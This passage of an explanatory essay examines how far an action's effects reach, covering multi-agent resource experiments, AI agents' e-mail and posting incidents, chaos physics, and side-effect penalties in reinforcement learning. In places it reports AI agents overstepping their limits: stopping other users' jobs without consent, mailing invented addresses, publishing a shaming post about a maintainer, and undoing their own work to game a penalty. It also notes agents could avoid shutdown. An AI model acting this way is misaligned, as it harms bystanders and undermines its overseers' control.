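In these incidents, agents affected people who had not asked for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studies people who each have their own agent and whose requests compete for a shared resource. Its 77 scenarios take place in four simulated settings: researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens, programmers share a queue for adding code before a release, patients share a full clinic calendar, and friends share a food order or a booking.

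In each scenario, they compared a single agent acting for everyone, called the coordinator, with a team in which every user had a separate agent. In the main version, the team's agents could send each other messages. Its results for two of the five models, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome, were:

| Setting | Coordinator, Claude Opus 5 | Team, Claude Opus 5 | Coordinator, Claude Sonnet 5 | Team, Claude Sonnet 5 |
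|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

Without messages, the teams in the token setting reached only 7% and 2%. The requests themselves were within the models' abilities, so Paliskara and colleagues attribute the differences to coordination. However, the coordinator also started with every user's request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having separate agents.

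Lack of information explained only some of the failures. When the facts arrived over several calls, some agent had all the necessary facts for 80% of the urgent patients whom Opus 5's agents failed to book. In the token setting, agents were less likely to take part in larger teams. With four users, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents acted at some point, but with sixteen only 10% did.

The GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. (The researchers used Sonnet 5 to judge whether there had been consent, and did not check its judgments against human ones.) Limiting each agent's footprint to its own user's jobs would be sensible and would prevent this interference. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the limit might reduce the total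 value of the finished work. The agents would also still compete for the same tokens.

In the shared orders and bookings, sending an agent a message did not guarantee that the agent would see it in time or follow it. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99% of runs, but it had entered that agent's context, the text the model works from, by the time the agent placed the order in only 47 to 67% of runs. Agents that had the request in context honoured it 56 to 68% of the time, compared with 19 to 36% for the others.

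Paliskara and colleagues then repeated runs that had failed with an added check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5's agents honoured the request in 73% of these runs, compared with 46% when the researchers repeated them without the check. Other settings needed different fixes. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the score of Opus 5's team from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's.

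These results are a reason for caution about testing agents one at a time. How well an agent serves its user depends on how many other people have agents and what those agents do, so the no-interference assumption fails here too. But the scenarios were deliberately built around scarce resources, so they don't show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

### Whether other people's choices are the agent's effects

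One could say that the footprint of a message is only the sender's outbox. When the send command returns, a program can check that the outbox has one more item. Whatever the recipient does later is the recipient's own action. Thielscher's advice to end a step as soon as someone could intervene also supports this view, because a recipient can always decide to do nothing.

The outbox alone is too narrow a footprint. Before their messages of thanks, the AI Village agents had sent about 300 e-mails to charities and game journalists, and Willison quotes the project's admission that the agents had invented most of the addresses. An e-mail to an invented address leaves the same record in the outbox as one that someone reads. E-mail is also delivered automatically, so it reaches a working inbox before anyone has made a choice. The footprint should therefore include at least the recipient's inbox,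 and arguably the time the recipient spends finding out what the message is.

The opposite view counts everything people do because of the message. The voting experiments are the best evidence for it. An estimated 280,000 people voted who would not have done so without the message, though nobody forced them to. A free choice can still be an effect of the message, and across millions of people such choices are regular enough to estimate. A sender who can predict them should take them into account.

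But the frame, which covers what the agent must leave unchanged, should not include these choices. An agent that warns people of a fire should change what they do. If it were strictly forbidden to influence anyone's choices, it could say almost nothing useful. If it instead had to guarantee what recipients would do, it would have a reason to pressure or deceive them. It makes more sense to restrict how an agent may use messages to influence people, for example by forbidding false statements and limiting how many strangers it may contact.

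Establishing that something is an effect of an agent's action also doesn't settle who is responsible for it. In the matplotlib case, the invented quotations would not have existed without the agent's post. But the reporter broke the ordinary rules of journalism by using an AI tool without checking its output, and nobody setting up a coding agent could have been expected to foresee that. The hostile comments are different because people publish accusations to persuade readers, and this post persuaded some, as such posts usually do. Whoever let the agent publish without review is therefore responsible for those comments, even if the commenters are too.

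The agent can't be held to account as a person can, so Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, blames the users of generative AI for ignoring matplotlib's policy. Shambaugh calls for rules that make operators liable and agents traceable to their operators. The operator took six days to come forward and remained anonymous.

If a human has to approve each message, as Willison proposes, someone is clearly responsible for sending it. Such approval would probably have stopped the post about Shambaugh and most of the thank-you e-mails. It would help less with effects that nobody can see in a single message. People designed and approved the 2010 voting reminder, and they still needed millions of voting records to learn that most of its effect was on the recipients' friends.

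## The gravity of a distant gram, and whether everything affects everything

The voting reminder of 2010 influenced people who never saw it, but only through friends who did. Gravity acts directly between any two masses, however far apart, and no wall or sandbox blocks it. In 1914, the mathematician Émile Borel argued that, for this reason, no gas on Earth is truly isolated. If one gram of matter far outside the solar system moves by one centimetre, its pull on the gas changes very slightly, and well within a second the molecules follow completely different paths than they otherwise would have. Every action moves some matter. If Borel was right, an exact list of what an action leaves unchanged would be almost empty, and no tool, robot or memory chip would have a small footprint.

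### Why small errors multiply

Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, works through a similar case, in which a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy moves its wing by a centimetre. The paper defends an unusual view of quantum mechanics, but this calculation needs only classical physics. When a mass m at distance r moves by Δr, the acceleration of a molecule on Earth changes by

Δa = 2GmΔr/r³,

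where G is the gravitational constant. For one gram, one centimetre and four light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵ metres per second squared. In the nanosecond or so before its next collision, the molecule drifts off its old path by around 10⁻⁸³ metres.

The collisions then magnify the drift. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, explains this by treating molecules as hard balls of diameter d. A molecule that arrives a small distance δ to one side strikes a slightly different point on the other ball. Because the ball is curved, the molecule rebounds at an angle that differs by about δ/d. It then flies a distance l to its next collision, and by the time it gets there, the difference in angle has become a sideways displacement of about

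δ × l/d.

In air, a molecule travels a distance l of about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions and has a diameter d of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, so each collision multiplies the displacement by roughly 300. Bouncing off a flat wall would not magnify it, because parallel paths would stay parallel.

Palmer uses a rounder factor of 1,000. Thirty collisions then multiply an error by 10⁹⁰, which is enough for the butterfly to make the molecule's direction completely uncertain. By the same method, Borel's gram needs about 25 collisions. Givental estimates that a molecule in air has five billion collisions a second, so 25 collisions take about five nanoseconds. The change in gravity travels at the speed of light, so those five nanoseconds begin four years after the gram moves.

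The calculation needs a correction, because only the difference between the pulls on neighbouring molecules affects their collisions. A pull that accelerated every molecule equally would move the whole gas together and leave every collision unchanged. Over the length of one free flight, the difference is about 10²³ times smaller than the change in the pull itself, but seven more collisions make up for this reduction.

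The physicist Michael Berry gave a well-known version of the calculation in a 1978 paper, *Regular and Irregular Motion*, using a single electron at the edge of the visible universe as the distant mass. Palmer puts the number of collisions needed at about 50, and Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* puts it at 60. With growth this fast, the difference is a couple of nanoseconds.

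Berry also considered billiards. According to *Can Your Gravitational Pull Affect Your Game of Pool?*, he found that predicting nine collisions in a row requires allowing for the player's gravity. A rough calculation gives a similar number. A 68-kilogram person standing a metre away shifts a ball by about two nanometres in one second. If the balls are 57 millimetres wide and roll a metre between collisions, each collision multiplies the error by about 17, and the ball misses its seventh collision. In a popular version, repeated by Siemens, the electron at the edge of the universe affects a billiard ball's fifty-sixth impact. Palmer and Givental describe the electron as disturbing a gas or fluid, and Givental points out that a real billiard ball would stop before its thirtieth bounce.

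Givental also simulated a frictionless table four metres square, with a round obstacle of radius one metre in the middle. He played the same shot twice, increasing the obstacle's radius the second time by 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length, below which physicists doubt that distance has any meaning. The two paths visibly separated between the 29th and 30th bounce off the obstacle, after nine seconds with the ball moving at 20 metres per second.

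Other systems are much less sensitive. In a perfectly regular orbit, an error in the frequency shifts the planet's position only in proportion to the elapsed time. By Givental's figures, an error of 10⁻³⁵ per second adds up to about 10⁻¹⁷ of a radian over the entire age of the universe. So gravity connects everything, but an effect this small becomes visible only where something magnifies it.

### An exact footprint larger than the Earth

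Here the gram is the footprint and a room full of air is the frame. Air is always moving, so "unchanged" must mean, as it did for robots, that the air does what it would have done anyway. Acting on the gram changes the exact paths of the air molecules, so the frame property fails for those paths. Safety monotonicity is not in question, because nothing faults.

Relativity guarantees one exact frame, because an action cannot affect a place that light from it has not yet reached. The footprint of an action that takes t seconds therefore fits inside a ball of radius ct around it, where c is the speed of light. For a tool call that takes one second, the radius is about 300,000 kilometres. This ball contains the whole Earth but not the Moon, so relativity alone would let the tool's specification frame the Moon but nothing on Earth.

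The ball also keeps growing after the call returns. Givental mentions that arguments like Berry's leave a loophole, because the universe as a whole might still be isolated. This loophole doesn't help a specification, because a footprint that contains everything leaves nothing to frame, as with whole states of memory.

To close the loophole, he argues that positions have no exact value, so chaotic motion makes the future open even for an isolated universe. This is a claim about determinism, which the frame rule does not depend on. An action can have many possible results and still be local, as the nondeterministic allocator is.

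### Russell and Norton on causes

In 1913, a year before Borel's calculation, Bertrand Russell had already attacked the idea behind footprints. Striking a match causes a flame only if nothing interferes, so an exact law would have to add that the match is dry, that there is no strong wind, and so on. Once the description covers everything that could interfere, it is so detailed that the same situation will probably never recur, and a law about it is useless. Russell thought that advanced physics does without such laws and instead uses equations that relate the whole state of the world at one time to its whole state at another. He said that the law of causality survived, like the monarchy, "only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm" (quoted in Norton 2003, *Causation as Folk Science*).

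A Hoare triple is the kind of statement Russell objected to, because its precondition is a short list of circumstances and its postcondition is supposed to follow without exception. The match is a problem for safety monotonicity, since adding something to the surroundings can make a reliable action fail, and Borel's gram is a problem for the frame property.

Norton turns the attack into a dilemma for anyone who believes that all of science rests on cause and effect. If this belief restricts what a science may say about the world, its record is poor. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space, but after centuries without a mechanism for gravity, nineteenth-century physicists grudgingly accepted such action. Others then reduced causation to determinism, but quantum theory can give only a probability of one half that a particular radium-221 atom will decay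 in the next 30 seconds. If the belief restricts nothing, calling something a cause adds no information.

But Norton wants to keep talk of causes. He thinks our best theories justify it within limited domains, just as they justify older theories. For example, physicists once took heat to be a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones and whose total amount never changes. There is no such fluid, but heat behaves like one as long as no process turns heat into work or work into heat. An engineer can therefore safely treat heat as a fluid when calculating how much of it escapes through a wall, but not when designing a steam engine, which turns heat into work.

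A footprint for a physical action could have the same standing. Anyone who relies on it then has to know where its domain ends, and Norton doubts that there is a general way to tell this for causal principles. Russell's argument is convincing against laws without exceptions, but it doesn't explain why people can usually predict what will happen when they strike a match.

### A rock on a desk

Elga (2005) tries to explain this success in *Isolation and folk physics*. His example is a rock lying on a desk. To calculate exactly what the rock will do in the next twentieth of a second, a physicist would need the exact state of the whole Earth, because light can cross the Earth in that time. Relativity alone would allow someone blinking on the other side of the planet to send the rock flying. Yet everyone assumes that the rock will stay still unless something nearby pushes it.

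He gives two reasons why the assumption works. The first is that forces from far away are either tiny or nearly constant. The nuclear forces fade quickly beyond the scale of an atom. Electric forces reach further, but few large objects on Earth carry a strong charge. Gravity is strong even at a distance, but large masses in our part of the universe do not suddenly shift, so their pull stays nearly constant. The second reason is statistical. A tiny difference in force changes the path of every molecule in the rock, but it is very unlikely to change what the rock visibly does.

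The laws of motion alone do not supply that second reason. They allow a boulder to hover if enough air molecules strike it from below and few enough from above. They also allow an arrangement of molecules in which a distant gram determines whether a rock stays on the desk or jumps off. Such arrangements are extremely rare, but calling them improbable requires an assumption about how likely each initial state of the world is. Elga suggests that Russell saw no way to reconcile causes with physics because he considered only the laws of motion.

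The second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, has the same status. Because of gravity, no system of reasonable size is completely isolated. The law is useful because a gas in a sealed canister comes close enough.

This reply works for the rock, but it supports a weaker frame rule than the one for memory. The frame contains only what people can see of the rock, and the conclusion is overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. Myrvold adds in *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement* that even a well-insulated system has far more detail than anyone models, and that the modelled part interacts with the rest. Most of the unmodelled part of the world is therefore inside the rock rather than far away.

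### Systems that react to small forces

A rock about to crack, or balanced on its edge, does react visibly to tiny forces. Elga divides many of the sensitive systems on Earth into two groups, one of which reacts only to particular influences. A good light detector, for example, can register a single photon, usually from one direction, but responds to almost nothing else. Such a device needs a slightly larger footprint that includes the light it detects.

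Others react to almost everything. Elga describes a machine with a speck of dust in a sealed glass container. Every ten minutes it whistles if the speck last moved to the left and beeps if it last moved to the right. Moving a one-pound rock on the Moon by one foot would soon change the series of sounds completely. An exact specification of the next sound would need a footprint that includes nearly every piece of matter for miles around.

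Elga's solution is to specify only that each sound is a beep with probability one half. Moving the Moon rock doesn't change that probability. To support this, he imagines a gambler who bets on the next sound using any rule based on things people can observe, such as betting on a beep whenever the euro has risen. Any such rule is extremely unlikely to make money over a long series of bets. To explain why the probability is one half, he borrows a comparison with a dartboard painted in a very fine black and white check. Unless a player can place every dart within a single square millimetre, about half of the darts land on black, wherever the player aims.

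The nondeterministic allocator became local in the same way, by leaving its result partly open. How much a specification must leave open depends on what observers can measure. In the 1970s, a casino could treat its roulette wheels as random, but someone who measured the initial speeds of the wheel and the ball could learn a good deal about where the ball would land, and gamblers tried to exploit this in Las Vegas. A specification that treats an outcome as random is reliable only against people who lack such measurements.

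It is also inadequate for anyone who cares about the particular outcome. If an engineer wires the dust machine to a power station so that a beep shuts the station down, the position of a rock on the Moon will determine whether a city has electricity tonight. Nobody could use the rock to cause a blackout on purpose, and the probability of a blackout is the same wherever the rock lies, but the effect is no longer microscopic. The atmosphere naturally amplifies small disturbances in a similar way. Palmer writes that once something has disturbed the molecules of the air, a large-scale weather pattern becomes uncertain within a couple of weeks. He suggests that the same might apply to the molecules in a person's brain, and therefore to the person's decisions, but his calculation covers only the collisions.

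### Causes that hold in changed circumstances

Borel's gram makes a difference to the molecules, and many philosophers count anything that makes a difference as a cause. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, argues that ordinary judgments about causes also depend on how easily the connection would break. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock. The bottle would still have shattered if someone in Chicago had not sneezed, if the wind had been a little different, or if Suzy had thrown a moment later. In a second case, Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The scratch also made a difference, but it would have made none if Billy had been absent or had promised nothing. Woodward calls the first connection insensitive and the second sensitive.

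By this standard, the connection between the gram and the path of any one molecule is about as sensitive as a connection can be. Moving the gram a centimetre sends the molecule to the left only if every other mass for light years around is exactly where it is. If anything else moves, the same centimetre may send it to the right. Woodward finds that some people deny that sensitive connections are causal, while others accept that they are but find them misleading or poor as explanations. He doesn't say who is right, and someone writing a specification doesn't have to decide, because no one can predict or control a result through a connection that breaks whenever anything else changes.

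Insensitivity covers half of what the frame rule requires. If throwing the rock breaks the bottle in nearly all surroundings, the frame has little influence on the action. But the action could still have a large influence on the frame, since flying glass might injure someone standing nearby. Elga's argument covers part of the other half, because it explains why the rock on the desk stays put when somebody does something elsewhere.

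Woodward also suggests breaking sensitive connections into less sensitive steps. Billy probably keeps his promises in many circumstances, and a thrown rock usually breaks a bottle. In the Cloudflare outage, too, the connection between a database permission and error pages around the world was very sensitive, but each step was reliable by itself.

### Isolation without nearness

Hicks and Demarest (2020), in *Isolation, not locality*, argue that science requires influences to be at least nearly isolated from one another, but does not require them to fade with distance. They see nothing unscientific in a theory in which things influence each other across a distance, and they think scientists can gather evidence for it in much the same way as for any other. Experimenters can study a distant influence if they can hold the others off, but could learn nothing from a system in which every part strongly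 disturbed every other part, however close together the parts were. A footprint may therefore be reliable even where influence does not fade with distance, although the examples so far might suggest otherwise.

This agrees with how separation logic uses the word "local". A local action may change two cells at opposite ends of memory, as long as it leaves the others alone. Outside computer memory, too, nearness is a poor guide to what an action will affect. Cloudflare's faulty file crashed machines on several continents within minutes, while other companies' servers in the same buildings presumably kept running.

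Hicks and Demarest also explore the possibility that what counts as local depends on which influences can be isolated, which reverses the usual order of explanation. The idea is speculative in physics but sensible advice for writing specifications, because someone has to choose how to divide the state, and it is better to divide it where influence is weak than along the lines on a map or organisation chart.

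### Rooms in a building

If the weak connections between parts of a system never vanish completely, dividing the system along them can only work temporarily. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found artificial intelligence, called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends on them, but only on their aggregate behaviour.

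Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. In a small version with invented numbers, room A has two cubicles at 30 and 10 degrees, and room B has two at 16 and 8 degrees. Every ten minutes, the temperature difference between the cubicles in each room halves, while the difference between the two rooms' averages shrinks by 1%.

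After 100 minutes, both cubicles in room A are at about 19.6 degrees. If we had treated room A as isolated, we would have predicted 20, an error of 0.4 degrees. After three and a half days, the error has grown to 4 degrees, because the whole building has settled at 16. To predict that final temperature, we need to know room B's average temperature, but not which of its cubicles was the warm one.

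So when a frame can no longer be ignored, it may be enough to add a single number to the footprint. Programs on a server cluster are a similar case. They can run independently while there is plenty of memory. When memory runs short, each program depends on how much memory the others use in total, but still not on what they are computing.

Weak connections are not enough, however. Simon and Albert Ando proved their results for linear systems, in which effects add up in simple proportion. Borel's gram affects the air far more weakly than two rooms affect each other through any wall, yet its effect cannot be ignored for even ten nanoseconds if the exact paths matter. This is because collisions magnify differences in position, whereas the flow of heat reduces differences in temperature.

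### A frame rule with a margin

As an illustration, weak connections and limited growth can be combined into an approximate frame rule. Let δₖ be the distance, after k steps, between the actual frame and the frame as it would have been without the actions. Suppose that each step multiplies any existing distance by at most L, and that each action adds at most e. Then

δₖ₊₁ ≤ Lδₖ + e.

At the start, δ₀ = 0. After one step the distance is at most e, after two steps at most e + Le, and after n steps at most

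e(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or ne when L = 1. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on L:

| Growth per step, L | Largest total disturbance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | about 2,096 |

If L is below 1, the total never exceeds e/(1 − L), however many actions follow. Old disturbances die away as fast as new ones arrive, much as a message's influence faded with distance in the network of friends. If L is even slightly above 1, the bound grows without limit as actions accumulate. In Borel's gas, L is several hundred per collision.

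When the frame is sensitive, reducing the effect of each action adds little time. With L = 1.01 and e = 0.001, the bound stays below 1 for 240 steps. Making e ten times smaller extends this to 463 steps, whereas with L = 1 the same reduction would extend the limit from 1,000 steps to 10,000. Givental makes a similar point about asteroids. If an error of 1,000 kilometres in an asteroid's position grows to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in ten years, an error of one Planck length grows to that distance in less than a hundred.

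Written as an inference, the rule is:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R⁺},

where R⁺ describes every state within the bound of one that satisfies R, and R is an assertion that the frame would have kept true if left alone. The margin around R plays the same role as the margin around a cutting tool. The conclusion about the frame may even be exact. If a cold store must stay below 5 degrees, would have stayed at 4, and receives a total disturbance of at most 0.01 degrees, then it stays below 5 degrees, with no approximation in that statement.

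The rule requires someone to know e and L, and for many frames no useful L exists. A program that accepts 200 features and crashes on 201 turns the smallest possible difference in its input into a complete failure. People's reactions are just as hard to bound, since one more e-mail may have no effect or may provoke a furious public reply. The rule also counts everyone's actions together, so a thousand agents that each stay within their own limit and add 0.001 in a single step add 1 in total.

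Every mass that moves anywhere changes the charge in a memory cell by some minute amount, so no cell is strictly undisturbed. But a bit flips only if a disturbance pushes the charge past a threshold, as in Rowhammer. The next refresh erases any smaller disturbance, as if L were 0, so the exact frame rule can hold for bits even though only approximate ones hold in the physical world.

### Which facts, and for how long

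How long a physical frame remains reliable depends on what someone chooses to record about it. The figure for the weather is Palmer's, and the others are Givental's:

| Fact about the frame | Initial disturbance | Time until the fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Path of a gas molecule | 10⁻³⁵ metres | about 10 nanoseconds |
| Large-scale weather | gravity of a butterfly in Andromeda | a couple of weeks |
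| Position of a planet moving between two stars, in a simplified model | 3 × 10⁻³⁶ metres | about 20,000 years |
| Path of the comet 3I/ATLAS | 10⁻¹⁶ metres | about 600 million years |

These are rough estimates, and Givental offers the planet only as a proof of concept. But they differ by a factor of more than 10²⁴, so we can't usefully answer whether everything affects everything without specifying a fact and a time period.

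The same object can be isolated in one respect and not in another. *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) considers Hyperion, a moon of Saturn about 280 kilometres across that tumbles chaotically. One photon of sunlight has less than 10⁻³⁷ of the moon's rotational energy, and no astronomer would include it in a calculation of how Hyperion turns. Yet Berry estimates that a single photon shifts the phase of the moon's quantum state through billions of full cycles. One photon can therefore go into the frame if the state includes only the moon's rotation, but not if it also includes the phase, because Hyperion is then not isolated for any length of time that matters.

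Physics therefore rules out a small footprint that is exact for every fact and for all later times. No agent could obey an instruction to leave the rest of the world exactly as it would have been, even if it only computed, because the electrons moving in its chips have gravity. Physics does allow an agent to follow an instruction to keep every other file on the disk the same until the task is finished, or to keep a cold store below 5 degrees until morning. Each of these instructions specifies which facts matter and when the obligation ends, and an engineer can work out how much disturbance it allows.

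## Penalties on an AI agent's side effects

A specification with a footprint limits in advance what an agent may change. The main alternative is to let the agent act anywhere but penalize it for the changes it causes. Researchers developed this approach mostly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to go around a vase in its path. The designer could add separate penalties for breaking the vase and for disturbing each other thing in the room, but having to list everything the agent should leave unchanged is the frame problem again. A single penalty on change in general would make the list unnecessary.

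### An AI that changes as little as possible

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose an AI that maximises

U = u − μR.

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. u has an upper limit, so no amount of success can outweigh an enormous R. R is measured by comparing the world in which the AI was switched on (X) with the world in which it stayed off (¬X).

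Any action alters countless details of the future, so an exact comparison would find two different worlds whatever the AI did. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by a long list V of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think the list would need millions or billions of entries to constrain a very capable AI. Two worlds with the same values on the list count as the same, and the penalty compares probabilities:

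R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|,

where the maximum is over all possible lists of values v.

Using probabilities also handles cases where a small action has a large but unpredictable effect. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who decides a very close election partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits. The effect is large, but many other small things could have swung the same vote. Nobody could have predicted the result from the breakfast, so the AI hardly changes the probability that either candidate wins.

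But this formula can miss large changes. Suppose the list has only 100 entries, each of which would be a fair coin toss without the AI, and the AI makes each 90% likely to come up heads. The most probable list is then all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. R is no larger than that, although the AI has strongly affected every entry. The formula works better against an AI that forces the world into one particular state. Armstrong and Levinstein offer it as one of several options. Another measures how much the AI's presence changes the expected success of each goal in a large, varied set. Later penalties are closer to this idea.

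### Charging for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, charge an agent for the states of the world it can no longer reach. Let N be the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

reach(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where the maximum is over everything the agent could do, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes slow routes count for less. With γ = 1, this is just the best achievable probability of ever getting to y. If s is the actual state, s′ a baseline state to compare it with, and S the set of all states, the relative reachability penalty is

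d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0),

summed over every state y in S. The agent's reward for each step is then its task reward minus βd, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

An agent is in a room four squares wide and two squares deep, with a box against the upper wall in the second column. The agent can push the box by walking into it but can't pull it. The agent can't get between the box and the wall, so the box stays in the upper row. The box has four possible positions, and the agent can be on any of the seven other squares, which makes 28 states. At the start the agent can reach all of them.

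The agent's task is to move the box off its square, and the agent stands just to the right of it. One step to the left pushes the box into the corner, where it stays for good. Only the seven states with the box in that corner remain reachable. Alternatively, the agent can walk around through the lower row and push the box to the right along the wall, which takes five steps. It can later push the box back, so all 28 states remain reachable. Suppose the task is worth 1 and each step costs 0.05. With γ = 1 and β = 1, the totals are:

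| | Into the corner | Along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before the penalty | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| States lost | 21 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Penalty | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Without a penalty, the agent chooses the corner. Any β above about 0.27 makes the wall the better choice, even though nobody specified that corners are bad.

A simpler penalty would be 1 whenever the agent can't return to the baseline state, and 0 otherwise. That would also work in this room, but the penalty would be the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In the grid that Krakovna and colleagues tested, the agent couldn't exactly undo either push, because moving the box back left the agent on the other side of it. The simpler penalty was the same for both pushes, so the agent took the shorter path and left the box in the corner.

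Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The upper sum measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the lower sum makes the penalty independent of the units of reward. In the room with the box, each of the four goals is to have the box in a different one of its four positions, and each is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it. Pushing the box into the corner makes three of the four goals unachievable, so the fraction is again 0.75. With the paper's usual λ of 0.67, the penalty is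 about 0.50, which leaves 0.45 for the corner, compared with 0.75 for the wall.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough. They say this works because the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve many others. If a machine breaks, for instance, nearly everything it could have made becomes harder to make.

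### Results from 2019 and 2020

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids, each with one tempting side effect, such as bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. An agent with a perfect model of the grid avoided all five side effects. Relative reachability, in its original configuration, failed two of the tests. They attribute the difference to other design choices and expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the choices they made for their own method.

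A harder test came a year later. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, while the side-effect score measured how far it had disturbed green patterns that the reward ignored. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which the agent generated from random exploration. The comparison is with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

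| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than the new method in the second and third tasks. In the fourth, where cells kept changing by themselves, the cruder penalty usually left the agent with no reward. Under the new method, the agent stopped moving when λ was large enough.

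Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought the same procedure was unsafe for μ, because a million small reductions might leave the AI idle and the next one might make it dangerous. The small grids can't settle this disagreement, since nothing in them is very dangerous.

### Unchanged compared with what

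Every such penalty needs a baseline to compare the world against, and Krakovna and colleagues tested three. The most obvious is the starting state. In their simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The customer can't undo eating it, so an agent penalized for changes from the starting state takes the dish off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent no longer interferes with the customer's meal, but a different problem arises in another grid, where the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

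The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It penalizes each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. This baseline avoided both failures in the experiments, but it also removes the incentive to undo harm. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce that penalty. They conclude that no existing baseline allows the agent to undo harm while preventing it from undoing its own work.

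Doing nothing may also lead to disaster, such as a crash if the agent is driving on a winding road. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

In an ordinary sequential program, these baselines agree about the frame because memory cells keep their values unless something writes to them. In a changing world, "leave the rest alone" could mean keeping the rest as it was at the start, letting it develop as it would have without the agent, or letting it develop as it would from its current state. The designer has to choose one of these, and the choice determines whether the agent should save the vase and whether the vase should remain safe afterwards.

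### Which things count, and until when

The penalty also depends on which states or goals the designer measures. The room with the box has 56 arrangements if we include those with the box in the lower row. The agent could never have reached those, but counting them doubles |S| and halves the penalty for the corner to 0.375. If the state recorded only the agent's position, the penalty would be 0.125, because the agent would lose only the corner that the box now fills, which is one of eight squares.

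A penalty can also measure the right quantity in the wrong way. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more of something harmless, such as oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the penalty counts a kilogram of either as the same amount of change. The designer has to list which kinds of waste matter, and the penalty was supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

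Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent could avoid being shut down without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements that nobody asked for. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job.

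A designer could weight each state or goal, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards an agent for preserving its ability to perform future tasks, and leaves the choice of those tasks to later work. Both proposals reduce what a designer has to specify. But if a weight is zero or a task is missing from the set, something is still left out of the frame, and the agent can change it without penalty.

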